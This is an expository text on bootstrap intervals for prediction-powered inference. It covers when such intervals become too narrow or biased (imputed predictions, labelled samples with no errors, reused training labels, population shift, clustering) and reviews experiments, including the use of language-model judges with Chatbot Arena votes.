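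When the slope is too low, no amount of unlabelled data can make an unweighted interval narrower than the classical one. Miao and colleagues also studied bone density in the UK Biobank, a large health database in which only 10% of participants have the relevant scan. They predicted the values for the other 90%, so N/n was 9, and estimated how bone density relates to sex, age, exercise and other characteristics. The standard errors of the six coefficients were 1.36 to 1.56 times the classical ones without a weight, and 0.89 to 0.92 times with a separate weight for each coefficient.

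For the coefficient of sex, these two results imply a slope of about one-third between participants' contributions to the coefficient computed from outcomes and those computed from predictions. Even with unlimited unlabelled participants, the unweighted standard error would still be about 28% larger than the classical one.

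## When the interval is narrow but wrong

A bootstrap interval can be too narrow if the labelled sample doesn't represent the model's prediction errors well. It can also be narrow but centred on the wrong value if the estimate is biased.

### Treating predictions as data

The easiest way to get a very narrow interval is to drop the correction term and compute an ordinary interval from the predictions for the unlabelled data, as if they were observed outcomes. This is called the *imputed interval*. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly substitute predictions for data, partly because data collection has become more expensive and fewer people respond to surveys.

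In the hospital example, 40% of patients have the condition, but the classifier predicts it for 42%. The imputed interval is therefore centred on 42% on average, however many patients it uses.

| Unlabelled patients | Width of a 90% imputed interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.162 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 1% |

With 100 patients, the interval is wide enough that it can contain the true share despite an error of 0.02, but with 10,000 patients it almost never does. PPBoot's interval for the same 10,000 patients and 100 diagnoses is more than six times as wide because it includes the uncertainty about how often the classifier is wrong.

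The same thing happens with real data. When Zrnic estimated the correlation between age and income from predicted incomes alone, the intervals were very short and never contained the true value. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, used a face-recognition system to estimate the share of time Japan's prime minister is on screen in television news. The system misses 18% of the prime minister's appearances, so the estimate is about 1.8 percentage points below the true share of 10.9%. Nominal 95% intervals from the predictions alone contained the true share in only about 20% of repetitions.

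### An earlier bootstrap correction

Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020), in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*, warned that treating predictions as observed data can cause extreme bias, and proposed a correction. One version uses a bootstrap, but a different one from PPBoot:

1. On the labelled sample, fit a model of how the true outcome relates to the prediction.
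2. Draw unlabelled cases with replacement, and simulate an outcome for each one from this relationship model, given its prediction.
3. Run the regression of interest on the simulated outcomes, and store the coefficient and its standard error.
4. After many rounds, report the median coefficient. Its standard error is either the standard deviation of the stored coefficients or the median of the stored standard errors.

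Motwani and Witten (2023) object in *Revisiting inference after prediction* that this procedure usually estimates the wrong quantity. The simulated outcomes depend on a case's features only through its prediction, so they lose any other connection between features and outcome.

For example, suppose researchers want to know how fast children grow, and their model predicts height from the parents' heights alone. If the parents' heights are unrelated to the child's age, the predictions and the simulated heights are also unrelated to it. The estimated slope of height on age then approaches zero as the samples get larger, although the true slope is positive. PPBoot does not have this problem, because every round includes a regression on the labelled children's actual heights.

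Motwani and Witten show that the 2020 method estimates the right coefficient if the model exactly predicts the average outcome given its features, and those features include the ones in the regression. They consider this assumption unreasonable in general. The imputed estimate would also be right under the same assumption, so the correction is reliable mainly when there is no bias to remove.

Motwani and Witten tested both methods in simulations with ten unlabelled cases for each labelled one. They trained three models on 300 cases each and held each model fixed, because researchers use models such as AlphaFold this way. The original simulations had trained a new model in every repetition. As the samples grew, coverage got worse for the imputed intervals and for the 2020 method. The prediction-powered method of Angelopoulos and colleagues had the right coverage with all three models.

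The algorithm can also make intervals too narrow, which is easiest to see for a mean. In the hospital example, the first step estimates the share of patients who have the condition, separately for those with a prediction of 1 and those with a prediction of 0. Both estimates come from only 100 diagnosed patients, but every round reuses them unchanged. With 10,000 unlabelled patients, the stored results have a standard deviation of about 0.005, while the estimate's true standard error is about 0.030. A nominal 90% interval would cover the true share only about 21% of the time, even though it is centred correctly on average.

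### Percentile intervals with few labels

PPBoot avoids both problems by resampling the labelled cases in every round, but its percentile interval is too narrow in small samples. With 20 cases, the bootstrap standard error of a mean is 2.5% too small. The percentile interval also in effect uses the normal multiplier of 1.645 for 90% coverage, whereas the *t interval*, the standard choice for small samples, uses 1.729 to allow for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. Together, these make the percentile interval about 7% narrower than the t interval, even without predictions.

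Hesterberg calculates that, when data are normally distributed, this leaves a nominal 95% interval covering the mean about 90% of the time with 10 cases, 93% with 20 and 94% with 40. Basic PPBoot has the same shortfall when the unlabelled sample is large, and tuned PPBoot has a larger one.

Comparing PPBoot with a t interval therefore exaggerates how much the predictions contribute. It is fairer to compare PPBoot with a percentile bootstrap of the labelled outcomes, which has the same weakness.

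Hesterberg's remedy, the *expanded percentile interval*, uses percentiles further out. For a 95% interval from 20 cases, it runs from the 1.6th to the 98.4th percentile instead of the 2.5th to the 97.5th. This corrects for the small sample but not for skewness, which can matter far more. If a population has a long right tail, a sample that misses the tail has too low a mean and too small a standard deviation. The interval is then short in the samples where it should extend far to the right.

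Hesterberg finds that for data from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, a percentile interval needs about 2,400 cases before each end misses the true value at close to the intended rate, and an ordinary t interval needs nearly 5,000. An accurate model's errors can be even more skewed, because most are close to zero and a few are large.

### When the labelled sample contains no mistakes

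Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients have a condition, and a classifier classifies 98% of patients correctly. Its mistakes are all false positives, so it predicts the condition for 32%. The hospital has 30 diagnosed patients and 10,000 undiagnosed ones.

The chance that the 30 diagnosed patients include no false positive is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In such a sample, Y − f is zero for every patient, so the correction term is zero in every resample. PPBoot then gives the imputed interval, centred on 0.32. Running more rounds does not change this, because resampling only repeats patients already in the sample.

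| False positives among 30 labels | Chance | Typical 90% PPBoot interval | Contains 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.312 to 0.328 | Almost never |
| 1 | 33% | 0.22 to 0.33 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 0.18 to 0.32 | Yes |
| 3 | 2% | 0.12 to 0.29 | Usually not |

Overall, the nominal 90% interval contains the true share about 44% of the time. The most common form of the interval is also by far the narrowest, and it misses the true share. A researcher who judged the method by interval width would therefore rate it highest in the samples where it fails.

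The point estimate is still good. Its true standard error is about 0.026, compared with 0.084 for the classical estimate, so a correct interval would be about 70% narrower than the classical one. But when the predictions make no mistakes in the labelled sample, PPBoot's interval is 94% narrower. Power tuning does not prevent this, because the estimated weight is almost exactly 1 when the predictions match every labelled outcome.

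The chance that a labelled sample contains none of this classifier's mistakes depends on the expected number of mistakes in that sample. That chance is 13% with 100 labels and 2% with 200. A more accurate classifier would need more labels to make the chance as small, so the interval's width would be harder to verify.

Even thousands of labels can be too few when the outcome is very rare. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, a random sample would contain between five and six frauds on average. Nominal 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference covered the true share of frauds 92.1% of the time, as did those from a method that used random labels without predictions.

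Coverage was only 63% to 82% for three methods that use predictions to choose which transactions to label. These methods favour transactions with uncertain predictions, but the model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample misses these frauds, both the estimate and the standard error are too low. The intervals came from formulas, so the danger of missing rare model errors is not specific to the bootstrap.

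### Remedies for rare mistakes

One remedy is to add a few invented cases before resampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested this on intervals for measures such as the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. When the true share was 95%, ordinary percentile intervals rarely reached their nominal 95% coverage in samples of 10 to 250 cases. Adding one invented success and one invented failure, known as *pseudo-counts*, raised coverage to 95% or more at every sample size and share presented.

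For a measure that depends on several kinds of mistake, Anglin adds one case of each possible combination of outcome and prediction. The same method can be applied to PPBoot, although Anglin did not test this. In the sample with 30 diagnosed patients and no mistakes, the four extra patients would include one false positive and one false negative. The interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.38, which contains the true share and is still less than half as wide as the classical interval. But the two invented mistakes determine most of that width, so adding these cases is a safeguard and does not measure the classifier's error rate.

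If the classifier were wrong about 9.5% of patients, almost five times the true error rate, it would still have a 5% chance of getting all 30 predictions right. The labels are therefore compatible with an error rate that high. A researcher who finds no mistakes, or only one or two, should report the number of mistakes beside the interval and consider using the classical interval instead.

The *studentized bootstrap* corrects for skewness much better than a percentile interval does, and it had the most accurate coverage overall in Hesterberg's simulations. In each resample, it divides the difference between the new estimate and the original one by a standard error computed from that resample. The distribution of these ratios determines how many standard errors the interval extends in each direction.

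*Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) explains that the coverage error of a symmetric studentized interval shrinks as 1/n², compared with 1/n for simpler bootstrap intervals. If a statistic has no standard error formula, the method normally requires a second bootstrap inside every round. The paper shows that about five inner resamples can be enough, which reduces the work from roughly a million calculations to about 6,000 when there are 1,000 outer rounds.

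Studentizing cannot help when the model makes no mistakes on the labelled sample, because the correction term and its estimated variance are zero in every resample. It is also unstable when the model makes a single mistake, because about 36% of resamples leave out the patient whose prediction was wrong. In those resamples, the standard errors are far too small and the studentized ratios are very large.

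### Training the model on the labelled sample

The errors in the labelled sample also look too small if the model was trained on those cases. If the model reproduced every labelled outcome exactly, the correction term would be zero and PPBoot would again return the imputed interval. Choosing among ready-made models by their errors on the labelled sample causes a milder version of the same problem.

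Lee and Kim measured the effect in simulations. The outcome was a wavy function of one feature plus noise, and they used kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, to learn the function from the labelled cases. Each simulated dataset had 500 cases, including the labelled ones, and they repeated each setting 10,000 times. The intervals below are nominal 95% intervals for the mean, calculated from formulas. "Reused labels" means that they used the same cases to train the model and to compute the correction.

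| Labelled cases | Classical width | Width with reused labels | Coverage with reused labels | Width with cross-fitting | Coverage with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | 2.30 | 0.83 | 57.9% | 1.97 | 91.7% |
| 100 (20%) | 1.63 | 0.78 | 84.4% | 1.12 | 93.7% |
| 150 (30%) | 1.33 | 0.76 | 91.3% | 0.91 | 94.8% |
| 250 (50%) | 1.03 | 0.74 | 93.9% | 0.80 | 95.1% |

With 50 labels, reusing them to train the model made the interval 64% narrower than the classical one, but the typical error of the estimate was only about 5% smaller. The interval was even narrower than the interval of width 0.90 that Lee and Kim obtained by using the true function as the model, so it was too narrow for any model trained on 50 noisy cases.

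More unlabelled data makes this problem worse. With 200 labels, coverage was 93.1% in datasets of 500 cases but 87.1% in datasets of 2,000. The larger dataset reduces the noise in the average prediction, which the formula estimates fairly well. The noise in the correction term, which the formula underestimates, therefore makes up more of the total.

*Cross-fitting*, the technique behind cross-PPBoot, avoids the problem. Lee and Kim divided the labelled sample into five parts, trained a model on four of them, predicted the outcomes in the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Cross-PPBoot typically uses ten parts. It averages the ten models' predictions for each unlabelled case, then applies ordinary PPBoot, which resamples the cases with their predictions attached. Every label is used for both training and inference, whereas a single split would reserve some labels for training and the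 rest for inference.

Cross-PPBoot does not retrain the models in each bootstrap round, so the stored results leave out the variation that a different training sample would cause. Lee and Kim prove that, for a mean, this variation becomes negligible in large samples if the models' predictions approach the true average outcome for each set of features. With 50 labels, the predictions are still far from those averages, which may explain why coverage in the table is 91.7% instead of 95%.

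Lee and Kim also propose training a single model on all the labels and correcting the variance formula for the model's flexibility. This gave slightly narrower intervals than cross-fitting, with similar coverage. But each type of model and statistic needs its own correction, and they derive one only for means with kernel ridge regression.

Neither remedy makes a poor model useful. In a second simulation, with a function that was harder to learn, reusing 50 labels gave an interval 39% narrower than the classical one, but the estimate's typical error was more than twice that of the classical estimate, and coverage was 41.8%. Cross-fitting raised coverage to 91.3% by making the interval twice as wide as the classical one. The extra width correctly reflected the harm done by the predictions. In datasets of 500 cases, the cross-fitted estimate had a larger typical error than the classical one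 at every number of labels, although the two were almost equal at 250. These results contradict Lee and Kim's conclusion that cross-fitting consistently outperforms the classical estimate.

### Labelled and unlabelled cases from different populations

All these intervals assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) notes that in many applications researchers may collect the labelled data in a different way. If the aim is to estimate the mean of the unlabelled population, the estimate is then off on average by:

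(mean of Y − f in the labelled population) − (mean of Y − f in the unlabelled population)

The two populations can differ in other ways without causing bias, as long as the model's average error is the same in both. But the average error often differs even when the model is as accurate in one population as in the other, both for patients with the condition and for patients without it. Suppose the diagnosed patients come from a specialist clinic where 60% have the condition, and the undiagnosed patients come from general wards where 20% do. The model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 in each place.

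In the clinic, the classifier predicts the condition for 58% of patients, so the average correction is +2 percentage points. On the wards, it predicts the condition for 26% of patients, but the true share is 20%. Adding the clinic's correction raises the estimate to 28%, further from the true share.

With 100 patients in each sample, a 90% interval would contain the true share about 56% of the time. If the number of undiagnosed patients rises to 10,000, coverage falls to about 19%, because the interval narrows around the same wrong value. Resampling cannot reveal the error because each round draws diagnosed patients from the clinic and undiagnosed patients from the wards. Every stored result therefore has the same bias.

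In this example, the researcher could tell from the difference between 58% and 26% that the populations differ. If a change affected the outcomes but not the predictions, the researcher would need labels from the wards to find it. The best protection is to choose at random which cases to label. If some kinds of case are more likely to be labelled, and the researcher knows by how much, weighting can correct for this, as in the Predict-Then-Debias bootstrap of Kluger and colleagues.

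### Cases that come in clusters

Cases can come from the right population and still not be independent. Broska and Howes's television data contain 67,062 frames, one for each second of footage, from only 2,266 broadcasts. If one frame shows the prime minister, the next probably does too. If the face-recognition system misses the face in one frame, it will often miss it in the next.

The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are broadcasts. It was 0.71 for the outcomes and 0.50 for the prediction errors. Anglin gives an approximation for how much clustering increases the variance of a mean when researchers sample whole clusters:

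variance multiplier = 1 + intraclass correlation × (average cluster size − 1)

With about 30 frames per broadcast, the multiplier for the prediction errors is about 15, so the interval should be nearly four times as wide as one that treats frames as independent. An ordinary bootstrap that resamples single frames would give too narrow an interval, as the ordinary formula does, because both treat 30 nearly identical frames as 30 separate pieces of evidence.

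For each setting, Broska and Howes drew 2,500 random samples of 2,266 broadcasts, with replacement, and revealed the human labels for some of the frames. Standard tuned intervals, which ignore clustering, were one-sixth to one-third as wide as intervals that allowed for it, and they contained the true share in only 25% to 54% of repetitions, against a nominal 95%. The new *cluster-robust* formula adds up the errors within each broadcast before calculating how much they vary. Its intervals contained the true share in 93% to 95% of repetitions in every setting except one, where only about 5% of broadcasts had labels and the figure was 88%.

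The corresponding bootstrap resamples whole clusters, following Hesterberg's general rule that resampling should imitate how the researcher drew the data. When a broadcast contains both labelled and unlabelled frames, the labelled and unlabelled samples are not independent, so PPBoot's separate draws are also wrong. A suitable bootstrap would resample whole broadcasts, each with all its labelled and unlabelled frames.

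When there are few clusters, resampling them can still give intervals that are too narrow. Anglin simulated 20 people with about 30 texts each. Resampling people, with pseudo-counts, gave 91.7% coverage for a nominal 95% interval. A *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples people and then resamples each chosen person's texts, raised coverage to 94.7%. But with only about three texts per person, the hierarchical version tended to give intervals wider than necessary.

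Clustering also changes how much the predictions can help. When Broska and Howes labelled whole broadcasts, and no more than 15% of them, predictions reduced the estimate's typical error by about half. When they spread the labels over frames from all the broadcasts, the reduction was 17% with 5% of frames labelled, and at most 5% with more. Most of the remaining error then came from which broadcasts were in the study, and predictions for other frames of the same broadcasts cannot reduce that. Spreading the labels still gave the more precise estimate, even though predictions narrowed the interval less. With 5% of frames labelled, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error.

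## What the experiments found

Zrnic tested PPBoot in settings where its assumptions hold. In each test, Zrnic took a fully labelled dataset, hid the labels of all but n randomly chosen cases, and computed a 90% PPBoot interval from 1,000 bootstrap rounds. Zrnic repeated this for 100 random splits at each of several values of n, then averaged the interval widths and counted how many intervals contained the value computed from the full dataset. For each split, Zrnic also computed a classical interval and, where the theory existed, an interval from the earlier formula-based prediction-powered method. None of the intervals in the table used a tuned weight.

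| Quantity | Source of predictions | Width of PPBoot's interval relative to the formula-based one | Coverage of PPBoot's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spiral galaxies | Image-recognition network | Essentially the same | About right |
| Odds ratio for protein disorder | AlphaFold | Slightly wider | About right |
| Median gene expression | Transformer | Much narrower | About right |
| Income and age, linear regression | Boosted trees | Similar | No shortfall noted |
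| Health insurance and income, logistic regression | Boosted trees | Similar | Slightly low |
| Correlations of income with age and with insurance | Boosted trees | No formula-based interval | About right |

PPBoot's interval was narrower than the classical one for every quantity. In the AlphaFold test, the odds ratio compares disorder in parts of proteins that carry a phosphate group with disorder in parts that do not. It divides the odds of disorder in one group by the odds in the other, where the odds are the share of disordered parts divided by the share of ordered ones. PPBoot's interval for this ratio was almost as narrow as the formula-based method's, and PPBoot needs only code that computes the ratio, whereas the formula-based method needs a special derivation.

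PPBoot's largest advantage was for the median, perhaps because the model's errors cancel when PPBoot subtracts one median from another. PPBoot's interval improved on the formula-based interval by roughly as much as that interval improved on the classical one. The results for the 25th and 75th percentiles were similar.

Zrnic suggests that more bootstrap rounds might correct the slight undercoverage in the logistic regression, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. With only 100 splits, a method whose true coverage is 90% would show coverage of 86% or lower about one time in eight.

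Zrnic then tuned the weight in the galaxy and AlphaFold tests, which narrowed both kinds of interval. For the odds ratio, the formula-based method tunes two weights and PPBoot tunes only one, but the widths were again similar. Cross-PPBoot also gave narrower intervals than setting some labels aside to train a model did.

### The gain measured in labels

Zrnic shows the widths only in graphs. In earlier work on most of the same datasets, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the gain more concretely, by the number of labels each method needs to reject a hypothesis at the 5% level with high probability. They calculated their intervals from formulas, with a weight of 1.

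| Hypothesis to reject | Labels, classical | Labels, with predictions | Labels saved | Implied width relative to classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds ratio is at most 1 | 799 | 316 | 60% | 0.63 |
| At most 20% of galaxies are spirals | 449 | 189 | 58% | 0.65 |
| The Amazon lost no forest | 35 | 21 | 40% | 0.77 |
| Income rises by at most $800 per year of age | 282 | 177 | 37% | 0.79 |
| The coefficient of income for health insurance is at most 0.000015 | 6,653 | 5,569 | 16% | 0.91 |
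| Median gene expression is at most 5 | 900 | 764 | 15% | 0.92 |

The last column assumes that each interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, which is roughly true when there are many unlabelled cases.

The reduction in labels needed depended on the quality of the predictions for each statistic, not on the amount of unlabelled data. In the insurance test, there were about 67 unlabelled people for each labelled one, and the predictions reduced the number of labels needed by 16%. The AlphaFold test had half as many unlabelled cases per label, and the reduction was 60%.

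For the odds ratio row, Angelopoulos and colleagues built a separate interval for each of the two shares and combined their extreme ends, which makes the result wider than necessary. The newer formula that Zrnic used, or PPBoot, would probably need fewer than 316 labels. For the income row, Angelopoulos and colleagues drew women four times as often as men for the unlabelled sample and reweighted the labelled cases to match, so the 37% saving comes from a weighted version of the method.

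The label counts for gene expression are also hard to reconcile with the statement by Angelopoulos and colleagues that their intervals were "much smaller" than the classical ones, since 764 labels instead of 900 implies intervals only 8% narrower. If that 8% also applies to Zrnic's runs, PPBoot's interval for the median was about 15% narrower than the classical one, so PPBoot could match the classical width with a little over a quarter fewer labels.

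### What a random split cannot test

A random split draws the labelled and unlabelled cases from the same population, so good coverage in these tests is no evidence that an interval would have good coverage if the two samples came from different populations.

The models were also well suited to their tasks. The galaxy network was trained on other Galaxy Zoo images, and the census models were trained on the previous year's data from the same survey. Zrnic reused these datasets to avoid picking favourable examples, but Angelopoulos and colleagues had originally chosen them to demonstrate the benefits of predictions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a typical model would help.

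Zrnic used normal theory for the classical intervals in every test except the two correlations, where she used an ordinary percentile bootstrap. For a mean with 100 labels, the choice between the two methods changes the width by only about 0.5%, far too little to explain the gains. It could matter more for the median, where the bootstrap and the formulas work quite differently.

The labelled and unlabelled samples together make up the full dataset, and the target is the value calculated from that dataset. The average prediction over the unlabelled sample is therefore closer to the full-dataset average than it would be if the cases were fresh draws from a larger population, which is how the intervals treat them. This can raise coverage slightly and hide a small shortfall. The effect is minor when the unlabelled sample is so large that nearly all the variance comes from the correction term.

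Angelopoulos and colleagues ran one test in which the population changed. They had 421,238 labelled images of particles in seawater from 2013 and wanted to count the plankton among 329,832 images from 2014, when the mix of plankton and other matter was different. Basic PPBoot would have applied the average error from 2013 to 2014, which would have been a mistake because the mix had changed. The researchers instead assumed that the classifier confused plankton with other matter at the same rates in both years, and used those rates to correct the 2014 count. The resulting interval contained the count from human labels, while the interval from predictions alone did not.

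### The Predict-Then-Debias bootstrap

In PPBoot's tests, the model always predicted the outcome. Researchers often have the outcome and lack a feature. For example, they may know house prices everywhere but have to estimate the length of roads from satellite images. The Predict-Then-Debias bootstrap of Kluger and colleagues covers this case, as well as labelled samples in which some cases were more likely to get a label than others. It works as follows:

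1. Put the labelled and unlabelled cases in one list, and draw as many cases as the list contains, with replacement. Each labelled case keeps its true values and its predictions together.
2. Compute the statistic three times: on the true values of the labelled cases, on the predictions for those cases, and on the predictions for the unlabelled cases. Store all three results.
3. After the last round, choose a weight for each coefficient from how its three stored results vary together.
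4. Combine the stored results using these weights, and take percentiles.

The estimate is the same as in tuned PPBoot, except that each coefficient has its own weight. The resampling differs slightly because the number of labelled cases varies between rounds. With 500 labelled cases in a list of 5,000, a typical round contains between about 480 and 520. Choosing the weights at the end avoids the extra bootstrap run that Zrnic uses to estimate λ.

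The existing theory also covers predicted features. In the house-price example, the first regression in each round uses measured road lengths, and the second and third use predicted ones. The correction term then accounts for how much the prediction errors shift the coefficient. The shift can go in either direction, and in Kluger and colleagues' data, ignoring the errors sometimes changed a coefficient by a third or more. Correcting the equation, as *PPI++* does, is harder with predicted features because the function to be minimised may no longer be convex.

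If cases had unequal chances of getting a label, the method weights each labelled case by 1 divided by its chance of getting a label, as surveys do, and each unlabelled case by 1 divided by its chance of *not* getting one. A case with a 20% chance of getting a label counts five times if it is labelled and 1.25 times if it is not. The researcher must know these chances. They can depend on the predictions and on features known for every case but, once those are accounted for, not on the missing values. For clustered data, the bootstrap draws whole clusters. For a sample with a fixed number of cases from each of several groups, it resamples within each group. Kluger and colleagues designed this grouped version only for a few large groups. They prove that the weighted version has the right coverage in large samples, but don't prove this for the clustered and grouped versions.

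Most of the computing time is spent on the unlabelled sample, because each round repeats the analysis on thousands or millions of cases. A faster version analyses the unlabelled predictions only once, so 2,000 rounds require one large regression instead of 2,000. It gets the standard error from ordinary software and, in each round, adds normally distributed noise with that standard deviation to the original result. This works because the unlabelled statistic is approximately normal in large samples and uncorrelated with the two labelled ones.

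### How it performed

Kluger and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 500 simulated studies and 90% intervals. The number of labelled cases given for an experiment is an average if it varied between simulations.

| Data and regression | What the model predicted | How cases got labels | Labelled cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein disorder, logistic | Outcome | Unequal chances | 1,000 | 7,500 |
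| House prices, linear | Two features | Equal chances | 500 | 5,000 |
| House prices, median | Two features | Equal chances | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Tree cover, linear | Outcome and a feature | Equal chances | 500 | 5,000 |
| Tree cover, linear | Outcome and a feature | Whole map areas | 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Tree cover, logistic | Outcome and a feature | Equal chances | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Income, linear | One feature | Fixed number per age group | 1,000 | 6,000 |

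There were only four to nine unlabelled cases per labelled case, far fewer than in most of the PPBoot tests. Under the tuned variance formula, ratios this low still allow 80% to 90% of the largest possible reduction in variance.

With a separate weight for each coefficient, the intervals were consistently narrower than the classical ones. Coverage was close to 90% in five of the experiments and slightly too high for protein disorder and the median regression. Kluger and colleagues attribute the high coverage for protein disorder to the simulation's design, which drew 7,500 cases without replacement from a dataset of 10,802. With this sampling, an average over about 6,500 unlabelled cases has only about 40% of the variance that the intervals assume.

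With every weight fixed at 1, some intervals were much wider than the classical ones, and Kluger and colleagues advise against this version. They also tried a full matrix of weights, which uses the predictions for one coefficient to help estimate another. A regression with four coefficients then needs 16 weights instead of 4. The full matrix made the intervals slightly narrower but also slightly lowered coverage, especially with clusters and age groups. Coverage fell because the weights had to be estimated, and it fell even with about 1,000 labels.

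The full bootstrap, the faster version and a purely formula-based method gave intervals with similar widths and coverage. The bootstrap's main advantage is therefore that it needs no new derivation.

### Language models as judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several ways of correcting a language-model judge's verdicts with a small number of human ones. They calculated intervals with formulas instead of the bootstrap, but for a mean the two methods give intervals of nearly the same width.

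One of the methods, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. It uses the human verdicts to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and then works backwards from the share of answers that the judge approves:

share correct = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hospital ward example uses the same idea as the plankton count. The classifier predicted the condition for 26% of patients, and its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9. Correcting the 26% for these error rates gives (0.26 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.20, which matches the true share of 20%, whereas PPBoot's correction from the clinic gave 28%.

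The drawback of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If both are 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so every error in the numerator becomes five times as large. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples the estimator has a higher variance than even the unweighted prediction-powered estimate, unless the judge is perfect. Their proof and tests assume that the two samples come from the same population, so they don't cover samples from different populations, where Rogan–Gladen is most useful.

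In the simulations, each dataset had 2,000 answers, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human verdicts. The judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. Tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than unweighted ones. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

These comparisons make the judge look more useful than it is, because they leave out the classical interval, which uses human verdicts alone. Its width can be calculated from the variance formulas. Suppose half of the answers are correct and 200 have human verdicts. With both rates at 0.6, the unweighted interval is 31% wider than the classical one and the tuned interval is only 2% narrower, so tuning mostly just removes the widening caused by a weight of 1. With both rates at 0.8, the unweighted interval is about 5% narrower than the classical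 one, and the tuned interval is 18% narrower.

A single weight can also be too crude when the judge gives ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In another simulation, the judge sorted answers into three equally common levels, rated 1, 2 and 3, while the true average quality at those levels was 1, 2 and some value from 3 to 9. With a single weight, the step from 1 to 2 counts the same as the step from 2 to 3. Replacing each rating with the average human score for answers with that rating is more efficient. If the top level has an average quality of 9 and unlabelled answers are unlimited, the variance formulas give an interval 81% as wide as the classical one without tuning, 47% with the best single weight and 27% with a separate average for each rating.

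### Real votes on chatbot answers

Chen, Lu and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, to each of three rivals. Two OpenAI models served as judges. A judge's sensitivity is the share of Claude's wins that it also scored as wins, and its specificity is the share of Claude's losses that it also scored as losses.

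| Rival | Votes | Claude's true win rate | GPT-4o-mini, sensitivity and specificity | GPT-5.2, sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 493 | 52.3% | 0.69 and 0.74 | 0.67 and 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 414 | 49.6% | 0.81 and 0.50 | 0.82 and 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 494 | 45.1% | 0.70 and 0.44 | 0.64 and 0.50 |

The sensitivities and specificities were estimated from a random tenth of the votes, or 41 to 49 comparisons, so each has a standard error of nearly 0.1. At least one pair of estimates seems to be quite inaccurate. GPT-5.2's sensitivity and specificity for Gemini 2.5 Pro imply that GPT-5.2 would prefer Claude in about 59% of comparisons, but intervals from its verdicts alone almost always contained the true 49.6%.

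The researchers then split the votes at random 1,000 times, keeping a tenth of the human votes each time, and computed 90% intervals.

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| Unweighted predictions | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Tuned predictions | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |

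An ordinary 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so on these figures the judges did not narrow the interval. Chen, Lu and colleagues instead emphasise that the tuned intervals were about three times narrower than the Rogan–Gladen ones.

The variance formula predicts slightly larger gains from using the judges, but they are still small. If the sensitivities and specificities in the table are right, the best weight would make the interval about 10% narrower for the most informative judge and about 1% narrower for the least informative. The most informative judge's verdicts on several hundred comparisons would then narrow the interval about as much as ten extra human votes, and the least informative judge's verdicts about as much as one.
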